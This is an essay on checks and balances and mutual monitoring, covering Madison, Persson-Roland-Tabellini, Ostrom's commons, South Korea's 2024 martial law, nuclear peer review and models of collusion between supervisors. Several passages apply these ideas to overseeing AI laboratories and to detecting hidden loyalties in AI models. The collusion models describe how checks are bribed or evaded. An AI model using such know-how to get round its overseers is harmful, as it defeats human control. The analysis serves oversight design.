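Madison explained in the *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787 and 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution, why dividing the tasks of government among branches was not enough. Virginia's constitution had declared its branches separate, but its legislature had taken over much of the others' work. In Federalist 51 he therefore wanted the officials in each branch to have the means and the personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Under the Constitution, the president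 can veto a bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees.

*Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* distinguishes dividing functions among branches from keeping a balance between them, two ideas that lawyers often treat as one. Suppose a charity has one employee order supplies and another pay the bills. Neither can do both alone, but the buyer can still order from a cousin's firm at twice the price unless the colleague can refuse to pay.

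Vetoes also improve on Hurwicz's circle of three guards because an official who faces a veto needs consent before acting, whereas Hurwicz's thief stole first and then had to buy silence. Vetoes do not entirely end the regress, however. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and other controls "auxiliary precautions".

### When division helps and when it makes theft worse

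Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, asked when dividing power helps voters whose main power over politicians is the next election. They concluded that it helps only if the two bodies have conflicting interests and must both agree before anything happens. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose a government can raise at most 100 a year in taxes, and public services cost 60. Politicians can pocket money, and voters re-elect those who take no more than a tolerated amount. A politician values money taken in one year at 0.8 times the same sum taken the year before, so taking an amount r every year is worth 5r in total.

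A single ruler could take the full 100 in one year, including the money for services, and then lose office. Stealing r every year and staying in office is worth 5r to the ruler. To deter the ruler from taking everything at once, 5r must be at least 100, so voters have to tolerate theft of at least 20 a year.

Now suppose a president and an assembly can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. If one of them raids it, the raider gets 100 less the other's usual r. To deter a raid by either, 5r must be at least 100 − r, so r is about 16.7 and together they take about 33.3. Dividing power this way increases theft because voters must let each of two people take enough to deter them from emptying the treasury. The companion paper *Separation of powers and accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) calls this a "common pool" problem.

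Requiring both to agree is not enough if they would split the proceeds equally. Each would get 50 from a joint raid and would need 10 a year to resist it, so the total is 20 again.

The outcome changes if the president proposes the total and the assembly divides it. Suppose the president earns a fixed salary, so a bigger budget gains him nothing and angers taxpayers. He will then hold the total down to what voters tolerate. The assembly could still raid the approved budget, so 5r must be at least 60 + r, and theft falls to 15. If the president must also sign the division, he will refuse to sign a raid, because he would lose his office and gain no money.

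| Arrangement | Taken each year | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 | 80 |
| Two bodies, each able to spend alone | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Two bodies that must agree and share the proceeds equally | 20 | 80 |
| President sets the total, assembly alone divides it | 15 | 75 |
| President sets the total and must approve the division | 0 | 60 |

The result of zero theft assumes that the assembly cannot bribe the president to sign. If his future in office is worth 20 to him, the assembly could pay him 20 out of a raid and keep the rest. Voters would then have to tolerate theft of 10, which is still only half of what a single ruler takes. A later section covers such side deals.

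The example also leaves out deadlock. If a disagreement shuts the government down, whichever body suffers less can demand concessions from the other. Dividing powers may also reduce useful spending. In *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997), a parliamentary system, where the government and its majority stick together, produces more waste than a presidential one but comes closer to providing enough public goods.

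### One agent with several overseers

The bodies in that example watch each other. Often they also watch a shared subordinate, such as a government agency that answers to several legislative committees. Economists say such an agency has *competing principals* and call the situation common agency.

Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) models this problem. In the model, several legislators can each pay to audit a project, but the findings leak to all of them. Each therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay, as small shareholders do.

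Suppose an agency overcharges by 12 and the loss falls equally on three committees. An audit costs 3 and would recover the money. Each committee would get back 4, so it would gain even if it paid for the audit alone, but it would rather another one paid. If the three decide independently and with the same probability, each audits about 13 per cent of the time, and there is a 65 per cent chance that none does. An earlier version in Gailmard's thesis, *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, adds the odd result that better auditing tools can sometimes leave the overseers worse off as a group.

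*Monitoring a Common Agent* considers investors who finance the same borrower. In its model, they monitor very little when they cannot coordinate and too much when they can. Several outside evaluators at an AI laboratory might also monitor too little, since each would be tempted to leave the most expensive test to the others. A jointly funded team with a named person responsible for each test would reduce that temptation.

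Another danger is contradictory orders. One regulator might tell a laboratory to keep every user's conversations for investigators while another tells it to delete them for privacy. The laboratory can then obey whichever order suits it and blame the other regulator. Clinton et al. (2014) found that the more congressional committees oversee an American agency, the less influence Congress has over its policy compared with the president. In India, a public works programme ran about ten per cent better where officials answered to one politician instead of several, according to *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*.

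These findings mostly concern getting an agency to act. Two vetoes cannot conflict, because an agent can obey both by doing nothing. Having several overseers is therefore safer when each can only block actions, provided that inaction is not itself dangerous.

### When one party holds every branch

Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that members mostly defend their party. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises Pildes's view that competition between parties, rather than between branches, drives government. When one party controls both the presidency and Congress, the offices remain separate but most of the conflict of interest between them disappears. In the budget example, the two bodies would again share the proceeds, and theft would rise from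 0 to 20.

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that powers are separate only under divided government, with almost no exceptions. The main exception is the courts, and it expects them to become less of one as presidents appoint like-minded judges.

The argument is strong as a description of the United States, but it doesn't show that division is useless. Party loyalty gives an opposition a reason to investigate the government, and that reason is probably more dependable than pride in an institution. The remedy is to give the opposition some power even when it loses. Germany's parliament, for example, must set up an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that voting systems can separate powers that a constitution joins, as well as join powers that it separates. A proportional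 system that usually produces coalitions makes it harder for one party to hold all the powers.

### When voters want the checks removed

Checks can also lose the support of the people they protect. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that checks leave politicians with less to steal, which also makes them cheaper to bribe. In a country with weak institutions, a rich and organised elite may do the bribing, so voters may prefer to remove the checks.

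Suppose a president could move 30 from the rich to the poor majority. If checks stop him from stealing, the rich might bribe him with 10 to leave their money alone, and the majority gets nothing. Without checks, he steals 20 from the majority. He then has enough that he wouldn't risk his popularity for a bribe of less than 35, which is more than the rich would pay to keep their 30. The majority gains 30 and loses 20, so it ends up 10 better off. It can therefore vote to remove the checks without being fooled. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik support the model with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, and with a survey of Latin American voters.

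In this example, the majority could do as well by openly paying the president an extra 20 and keeping the checks, but voters would have to accept a very high salary for a politician they distrust. The bargain also lasts only while voters can dismiss the president. Venezuelans who had accepted a stronger president found it much harder to reverse that choice once the supreme court turned against the elected legislature.

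### South Korea's martial law

South Korea's recent crisis tested whether divided powers could check a president who commanded the army. In December 2024 the opposition Democratic Party held 170 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly (Asia News Network, *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo*, 2025). The conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had vetoed or held up its bills. The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against his officials, and one of its committees had passed a budget containing only cuts. Each side had blocked the other, and Yoon used soldiers to try to break the deadlock.

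He declared martial law on the night of 3 December, and the accompanying decree banned the Assembly's activities. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members (151) demands it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) gives most of the times in the following table. The entry for the helicopters' second trip is from the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, and the entry for the general's call is from testimony in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

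| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses to let the army's helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly, about 40 minutes late |
| 00:16 | They leave to fetch more troops, who are slow to board |
| 00:50 to 01:00 | A general relays Yoon's order to break down the door and drag the members out |
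| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| About 04:30 | The cabinet lifts it |

All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The main opposition party held 170 seats, enough to end it alone, so the vote doesn't refute Levinson and Pildes. If Yoon's party had held those 170 seats, the 18 rebels and all 130 other members would have been three votes short of a majority.

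The cabinet failed as a check. Ministers are a weak check when the president appoints them and they can advise but not block him. Yoon had to consult the cabinet before declaring martial law, but he told 11 members of his decision instead of asking for their views. He summoned nine others too late or not at all, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. In a later case, the Supreme Court called the meeting little more than a formality and said it could not have constrained him (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*).

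### The officials who refused or stalled

The Assembly's veto worked only because its members could get into the building, and that depended on people with no formal power to stop the president. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused to clear the helicopters because nobody would tell him why they were flying. Seven military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers. One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the order illegal. Outside the Assembly, protesters surrounded an armoured vehicle, and some members climbed the fence to get past the police.

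Other officials who took credit for resisting are harder to judge. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, told parliament that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag members out, but the brigade commander below him testified that Kwak had passed it on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling his troops not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. A special prosecutor decided not to charge him, but in August 2026 other prosecutors did, over his part in the deployment. They said he had sent soldiers to the Assembly with batons before giving that order, while his lawyers said he had stalled on purpose (Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). The national police chief also claimed to have defied Yoon, but a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his role, and he has appealed.

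When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to end martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively (Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Delury (2025) credits the constitution's design in his title, *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, while Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that the institutions worked because citizens and lawmakers acted. The timeline supports both. The crowd had no legal means of ending martial law, and the Assembly could not have used its legal power to do so without the delays. Software trained to obey the president would not have delayed the helicopters to ask why they were coming.

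If the Assembly had moved more slowly, it might have failed to end martial law that night, because it could not lawfully do so with fewer than 151 members in the chamber. Without the colonel's refusals, the helicopters could have landed at about 23:00, when fewer members would have been inside. Kwak relayed the order to drag members out at most 12 minutes before the vote, and more troops were on their way.

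Officers waiting to see which side others would take would then have had the president's orders and no resolution against those orders. Even after the vote, Yoon visited the martial-law command centre, and the decree stayed in force for more than three hours. Investigators suspect that some officers prepared for a second declaration, but a court refused to order the arrest of a former chairman of the joint chiefs of staff in that inquiry (SBS Star's *Court Denies Arrest Warrant for Former JCS Chairman Kim Myung-soo*).

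### Removing Yoon and trying him

Impeaching a president takes 200 votes in the Assembly, so the motion against Yoon needed support from his own party. The first attempt failed when most of the party's members boycotted the vote. A second motion passed on 14 December 2024 with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from his party.

Removal then required the votes of six Constitutional Court justices. Only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so one dissent would have returned Yoon to office. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, declined to appoint the three justices the Assembly had chosen. After the Assembly impeached Han too, his replacement as acting president appointed two of them. Hong recounts in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the eight justices removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, 111 days after the case began. They rejected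 his claim that he had meant martial law only as a warning, and said he should have used the constitution's remedies against the Assembly.

The criminal courts were slower. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that he maintains his declaration of martial law was a lawful use of his powers, and that the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing cabinet members and using his guards to resist arrest.

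By December 2026 prosecutors had charged 75 people, and trial courts had acquitted 15 of those accused of insurrection (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*). On 19 November the Supreme Court ruled that declaring martial law had been unconstitutional, and that an insurrection conviction requires proof that the defendant was at least willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order. It overturned part of Han's conviction, and the Democratic Party responded by seeking to impeach the chief justice.

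The Democratic Party now holds the presidency as well as the Assembly. A majority of the Assembly can impeach the chief justice, which would suspend him until the Constitutional Court decided his case, and the party has enough seats to do that alone. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Two years after martial law, is democracy safe?* calls this another crisis for the constitutional order. President Lee Jae Myung has promised constitutional changes to prevent another insurrection.

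## Can participants police one another with no authority above them?

South Korea's Assembly could end martial law because the constitution gave it that power. Farmers who share a canal, or companies in a dangerous industry, may have no constitution to rely on, but some of these groups have kept their members in check for decades or even centuries by watching and punishing one another.

Political scientists call the wider idea *polycentric governance*, meaning rule by several partly independent centres of authority that watch and adjust to one another. It began as an argument about American cities. Reformers thought that a metropolitan area with dozens of small governments was chaotic and wanted to merge them into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who called this ideal "Gargantua", replied that many formally independent centres could still work as a system if they competed, made contracts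 and took account of one another's choices. They also allowed for a central body that could settle disputes, so a polycentric system can include a higher authority.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent Ostrom, spent decades testing the idea. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in several American cities and found no large central department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. She also studied fisheries, forests and canals, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes leaves less for everyone else. Many economists expected users to ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes communities that avoided this by running the resource themselves.

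### The farmers of Murcia

Farmers around Murcia, in the dry south-east of Spain, share river water by taking timed turns. Each farmer opens their own gate at a set time for a set period, without knowing how much water the canal will hold. If one farmer's turn ends at ten o'clock, when a neighbour's begins, the first farmer would gain by leaving the gate open for another ten minutes, and the neighbour would lose ten minutes of water. The neighbour has to be at the canal at ten anyway, so they will notice. The neighbour cannot easily start early either, because the first farmer will be there to close their own gate.

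*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes a similar effect in Peru. Farmers there finish watering one section of land before moving to the next, so anyone who waters out of turn does it in public.

Neighbours may not catch a farmer far up the canal who opens a gate at night, so Murcia's irrigation communities also employ guards. The farmers of each canal section nominate the guards, who usually come from that section. Guards patrol the canal, report offences and give evidence when one farmer accuses another. Cases go to a court called the Council of Good Men, which has five canal officials and two inspectors. The communities draw new members by lot each month from about 30 canals. The mayor presides but votes only to break a tie.

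In Murcia, the guards report on the farmers, the farmers choose the guards, and the judges are officials of the farmers' own communities. Hurwicz's circle of three guards failed because only the thief watched the last guard. But in Murcia, many farmers lose water if a guard is dishonest, and a water thief cannot know who the judges will be next month.

Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines compensate their officers with the use of plots at the tail end of the canal, where water runs short first. Officers who let farmers upstream take too much water harm their own crops.

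### What the field studies found

Ostrom found no specific rule that the successful communities shared, but she found eight broad regularities, which she called design principles. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to them. For 77 cases, they recorded which conditions the community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The table shows the conditions on monitoring, penalties and disputes, and omits cases with too little information.

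| Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |

More than a third of the failed communities had monitors, so having them did not guarantee success. Success depended more on whom the monitors answered to. In one forest in Nepal, local users hired two guards and paid them with contributions from every household. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to cut too much wood.

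The figures on accountable monitors come from only 38 cases, and researchers who knew that a community had failed may have looked harder for something missing. The condition of a shared resource can also affect whether a community hires monitors. A study of 95 community forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them after it had deteriorated. That pattern would make guards look less useful than they are, so it doesn't explain the results in the table.

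Graduated penalties have the weakest support of the four conditions. They make sense because a small fine for a first offence allows for honest mistakes and keeps the offender in the group. But in one district of Zimbabwe, villagers told a researcher they would rather spend time reaching agreement than impose penalties. In the cases Ostrom's team studied, nobody threatened to stop cooperating for ever after one offence, as people do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

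### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Successful communities usually talk, watch one another and punish all at once, so field studies cannot easily show which of these matters. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes claimed in 1651 that agreements are only words unless a ruler's sword backs them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements alone, penalties alone, and both together.

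In every round, eight people each received tokens that they could put into a fund with a fixed return or into a common pool, where each token earned less as the total rose. The group would earn most with 36 tokens in the pool, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 8 each, for a total of 64.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each token in the fund earns 5, and each token in the pool earns 23 minus a quarter of the number of tokens there. With 36 tokens in the pool, each earns 14, and the group makes 324 more than it would from the fund. With 64 tokens, each earns 7, and the group makes only 128 more. But if everyone else puts in 4.5 tokens, the average that is best for the group, a member who puts in 10 raises their own extra earnings from 40.5 to about 76 and lowers everyone else's by about 6 each.

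Punishing that member creates another dilemma. Suppose a fine of 36 would cancel the gain from cheating but would cost whoever imposes it 9. The cheating takes about 43 a round from the seven others together, so the group would gain from the fine, but it takes only about 6 from each of them, so nobody would pay 9 to stop it for one round. Even if the fine stopped the cheating for good, each would prefer that somebody else pay. Punishment is thus another contribution that people can shirk, and if everyone shirks it, the threat of a fine won't deter cheating.

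In the experiments, people who could neither talk nor fine one another put even more than 64 tokens into the pool. Groups that could meet between rounds did much better, although members still decided in private and nothing enforced their promises. They usually agreed on a limit and mostly kept to it. Members saw only the group's total, so they could scold whoever had broken the agreement only without knowing who it was.

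When people could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they imposed many fines, although theory predicted none. Most fines hit people who had overused the shared pool, though some looked like revenge on members who had used it sparingly. The fines raised earnings before costs, but people imposed so many that the groups ended up worse off after paying for them.

The best results came from groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines. They earned 90 per cent of the maximum even after subtracting the fines, because few members broke the agreement. Part of this may be because groups that can agree on penalties were more cooperative to begin with. Ostrom helped run later experiments in which people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talking did more than penalties there too, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological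 systems* (2010).

Penalties from outside can even do harm. In an experiment with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests, researchers let people in five villages discuss how much to harvest. In five other villages, they imposed the best limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private fine for exceeding it. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who had only talked.

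Outside laboratory experiments, communities avoid much of the problem of people shirking the work of punishment because they do not rely on volunteers. They hire a guard and share the cost, and it is easy to see which household has not paid. Murcia shares out the work of judging by lottery, and because turns rotate, watching takes almost no effort.

### An agreement in the shadow of a court

Some of these groups could turn to a government. In the Raymond Basin, near Los Angeles, cities and companies pumped underground water faster than nature replaced it. Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. In 1937, after failing to negotiate a voluntary cut, it sued the others.

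A referee's report in 1943 found that pumping was about a third above the safe level. The parties then faced a judge who might favour the owners of the land above the water or the companies and cities that pumped it for use elsewhere. In Ostrom's simplified account, the landowners had been taking 12,000 units a year and might get only 4,000, while the others had been taking 18,000 and might get only 10,000. Cutting everyone by the same proportion would leave the landowners with 8,760 and the others with 13,140. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to do that, and another signed later.

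The court imposed the agreement on the last holdout and appointed a state agency to monitor compliance. The parties wrote their own rules and probably understood their needs better than any judge could. But they had failed to agree before the lawsuit, so the court's power to impose something worse was essential.

### How New York's banks policed one another

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began with an agreement among the banks themselves. New York's banks founded a clearing house in 1853, sixty years before Congress created the Federal Reserve. Before then, porters carried cheques from each bank to all the others to collect payment. At the clearing house, the banks exchanged all their cheques in one room and paid only the differences.

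Each bank had good reason to care about the others' finances. If a member failed before settling, the rest could be left with cheques it would not pay. Depositors who could not tell a sound bank from a weak one might also rush to withdraw from both. The association could therefore inspect a member's books, fine it or expel it. Every customer would learn from an expulsion that the other banks no longer trusted that member. In 1858, after a panic, most members agreed to hold coin worth at least a fifth of their deposits.

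In later panics, a member short of cash could hand over securities and receive loan certificates, which the others accepted instead of cash. All the members shared the loss if a borrower failed, so each had a reason to want someone to check the borrower's accounts. The economist Gary Gorton argued in a 1985 article that in a panic the members behaved almost like a single firm.

The clearing house could also force out a bank's president. In October 1907, the Mercantile National Bank needed help after the collapse of a speculation in copper shares linked to its president, F. Augustus Heinze. The other banks examined its books and supported it on condition that Heinze and his directors resign.

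The clearing house had less power over trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did. In 1903 it told the trusts that used its services to keep more cash in reserve, and most of them stopped using the services. The 1907 panic soon reached the trusts. The Knickerbocker Trust paid out about $8 million in a few hours and closed, and it was the financier J. P. Morgan who organised the rescue of others.

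Government played a part. Federal officials examined national banks from the 1860s, courts enforced contracts, and the authorities tolerated banks that illegally refused to pay out cash in a panic. In 1907 the Treasury also placed about $25 million with New York banks. But the clearing house had set its own reserve rule before federal supervision existed, and other banks made the threat that forced Heinze out. The banks did most of the policing of clearing house members, and they did it for their own benefit. In panics they stopped publishing the condition of individual banks, so depositors could not see which ones were weak.

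### Peer review among nuclear operators

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other companies with reactors realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends days watching people work and then grades the plant. Someone who runs a similar reactor can recognise a careless control room even if it breaks no regulation. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare. A poor grade embarrasses them in front of their peers and can make insurance more expensive.

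Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their plans for reform were inadequate, and the chief executive soon retired. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that the institute's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

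Besides fear of public anger, the state gave each company a financial reason to care about careless operators at other companies' plants. Since 1975, federal law has made reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, and each owner's share can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the two decades after INPO's founding. Regulation also became stricter in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the peer reviews contributed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a serious danger that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

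Government did more of the work here than in nineteenth-century New York, because it licensed the plants, inspected them and could close them. INPO added expert judgement about plants that met the legal minimum but were badly run.

### When mutual policing works

Members can police one another only if they expect to deal with one another again. New York's banks met every working day, and Murcia's farmers meet each time their turn for irrigation water comes. The threat of losing future dealings does little to deter a bank that is about to fail or a company that is leaving the industry.

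Participants also have to see what the others do. In Alicante, the irrigation community posts a notice outside the tavern showing how much water each farmer received in the last rotation. Rival AI laboratories can see the models a competitor releases, but not what its chief privately orders an engineer to build. Proposals for laboratories to watch one another, which a later section describes, depend heavily on solving this problem.

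Penalties have to be mild enough that members will impose them. If the only penalty is expulsion, members will hesitate to use it for a small offence, and a member who knows this can commit many small offences. Small fines can also fail if the gain from cheating is very large, so the group needs a severe penalty in reserve.

Most mutual policing punishes offences after they happen, so the group has to survive them. A farmer who loses ten minutes of irrigation water can complain afterwards. The nuclear industry could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident released little radiation. A group might not survive if the head of a laboratory seized control of a state, so peers would need a veto over the steps leading to it.

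A dominant member can weaken the system because the others may not dare to punish it. Pasadena, which used half the basin's water, accepted the same proportional cut as everyone else, but it did so before a judge. A group that relies on its strongest member in a crisis also acquires a leader nobody chose, as happened with Morgan in 1907.

Members who can easily leave will do so when the rules begin to hurt them, as the trust companies did. A reactor owner would find it harder to leave INPO, because the industry's mutual insurer expects its members to belong and the owner could not easily operate without insurance. Countries have no similar tie to their treaties. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, with no authority above either country. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a forbidden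 missile, and nobody could make either country return.

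## When do overseers collude instead of checking each other?

Murcia's farmers report water thieves because the thieves take their water. An overseer who loses nothing from an offence may do better by keeping quiet in return for a share of the gains. Economists call this *collusion*. An overseer may collude with the person being watched, as in Juvenal's satire, or with another overseer when the two were supposed to check each other.

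### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article, models collusion in a hierarchy with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor can see things about the work that the principal cannot. The three might be a government, a contractor and the officials who inspect the contractor.

Suppose a job costs a contractor either 100 or 60, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. A ministry pays 100 so that the job always gets done, and the contractor keeps 40 whenever the cost is 60. The ministry then hires a supervisor, who finds proof of the cost in 80 per cent of the jobs that cost 60. She can hide the proof but cannot invent it. If she hands it over, the ministry pays only 60.

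If the ministry could see every payment between the other two, a flat salary would keep the supervisor honest, because she would gain nothing by lying. Before her salary, she would save the ministry 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 per job on average. But the contractor would give up to 40 for her silence, and a supervisor on a flat salary has no reason to refuse. The ministry therefore has to reward her for handing over proof, and the reward must satisfy

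R ≥ k × S

R is the reward, S is what the agent gains if the truth stays hidden, and k is the value to the supervisor of a favour that costs the agent 1. Secret deals waste something, so k is usually below 1. If k is 0.7, the reward must be at least 28. The ministry then keeps only 12 of each 40 it recovers, or 4.8 per job, and should hire the supervisor only if her salary is below that. If k is 1, the reward must be the whole 40, so the supervisor is useless to the ministry. The supervisor is useless for the same reason in Tirole's example of an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces.

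Part of the waste comes from the need to hide the favour. Money leaves evidence, so the agent usually rewards the supervisor in other ways. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and workers reward a lenient foreman by keeping the workshop peaceful. The principal may see the favour but be unable to act, since a contractor can always claim to have hired an official for his talent. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) finds that the amount of waste depends on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is, among other things.

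An organisation can also limit collusion by giving supervisors less discretion, so that they have fewer favours to sell. Tirole thought this explains why so many organisations run on impersonal rules. A clerk with no discretion may agree that a rule makes no sense in your case and still apply it, but nobody can bribe the clerk to make an exception.

Heavier punishment can make collusion worse because it raises the bribe a manager may offer the auditor, as Kofman and Lawarree (1993) showed in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. If exposure also meant prison, and the contractor would pay 60 to avoid that, S would rise to 100 and the supervisor's reward to 70, far more than the 40 the ministry recovers. For a laboratory chief who faces prison and the loss of a company, S could exceed anything an overseer might earn honestly.

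The contractor can also pay the supervisor not to look. Suppose looking takes effort that she values at 2. The contractor has an 80 per cent chance of losing 40 if she looks, so he would give up to 32 to keep her away, which is worth 22.4 to her. With a reward of 28, looking would earn her 0.8 × 28 = 22.4 on average, less the 2 for effort, so she stays away unless the reward rises to 30.5. The increase is small because looking is easy and usually finds something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, found that the principal can ignore this kind of deal in such conditions. The deal is a more serious danger where checks are slow and often find nothing, as with a search for a hidden loyalty in an AI model.

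### Dividing what each overseer knows

Splitting information between two overseers can leave each with less to trade for favours, as Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed for regulators in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. The example that follows uses invented numbers. From here on, suppose that favours lose no value in transfer, so k is 1.

A contractor can inflate the bill for materials, the bill for wages, or both. He gains 10 from inflating one and 40 from inflating both, because two false bills make each other more believable. A single regulator who checks both bills can take a bribe of 40 to stay silent, so the ministry must pay the regulator 40 for an honest report.

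Now one regulator checks materials and another checks wages. The first finds a false bill for materials but cannot tell whether the wages are false too. If he asks for a bribe of 30 and the contractor has nothing else to hide, the contractor will refuse. The regulator can ask for at most 10 if he wants to be sure of a deal. The same is true of his colleague, so rewards of 10 each, or 20 together, keep both honest.

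Laffont and Martimort's result holds when regulators make only safe offers of this kind, which the agent will accept whatever he is hiding. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might ask for 30. If the two regulators share what they know, they have the same information as the single regulator did and can sell their silence for the same 40.

Decisions made at different times can be divided between overseers in a similar way. A regulator that approved a dangerous plant has a reason to avoid investigating an accident there, since the investigation may reveal its own mistake. An investigator who had no part in the approval has less reason to avoid it.

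### Setting two supervisors against each other

Two supervisors who know the same things can also check each other. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) proposed this as a way to end the regress.

Suppose the ministry sends two supervisors to the contractor at the same time, and each finds the proof. If their reports disagree, the one who reported the proof gets 30 and the one who hid it loses 30. If the reports agree, neither gets anything extra. The contractor has 40 to spend on bribes, so he can offer each supervisor 20. The table shows what each gains beyond a salary, with the first supervisor's figure first.

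| | Second reports | Second keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports** | 0, 0 | 30, −10 |
| **First keeps quiet** | −10, 30 | 20, 20 |

If the other supervisor keeps quiet, reporting earns 30 and silence earns 20. If the other reports, reporting earns nothing and silence loses 10. Each therefore reports, whatever the other does. Two suspects face the same choice when the police offer each a deal to testify against the other. To bribe both supervisors, the contractor would have to offer each at least 30, or 60 in total, which is more than he stands to gain. The ministry recovers the whole 40 and never pays a reward, because the supervisors never disagree. Its only extra expense is the second salary.

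That salary is a reason to send the second supervisor later, and only when the first finds nothing. But the scheme can then fail completely. If each supervisor knows the order, the second knows that the first has taken a bribe, and could earn 30 by exposing the first. The contractor pays the second 30 to stay silent. The first foresees this and accepts a bribe of next to nothing, so the contractor keeps almost 10. No penalty is large enough to prevent this, because nobody ever exposes the first supervisor.

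Hiding the order from both supervisors does not solve the problem. If the contractor offers each of them 16, a supervisor who expects the other to take the bribe has an even chance of earning 30 by refusing, since the 30 depends on the other having gone first. That chance is worth 15, so the supervisor takes the 16. If each expected the other to refuse, both would refuse for fear of the penalty. But the contractor and both supervisors are better off when both take the bribe, so Kofman and Lawarrée expect that outcome.

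The proposed remedy is to sometimes tell the second supervisor the order, without telling the contractor when. Suppose the ministry does so half the time. A second supervisor who knows the order will want a bribe of 30. A supervisor who doesn't know it risks exposure and will want at least 20. The contractor must also allow for exposure, and can afford no more than about 13 for each supervisor. With a reward of 35 and a penalty above 85, the ministry could send the second supervisor to only half the cases where the first found nothing and still deter collusion.

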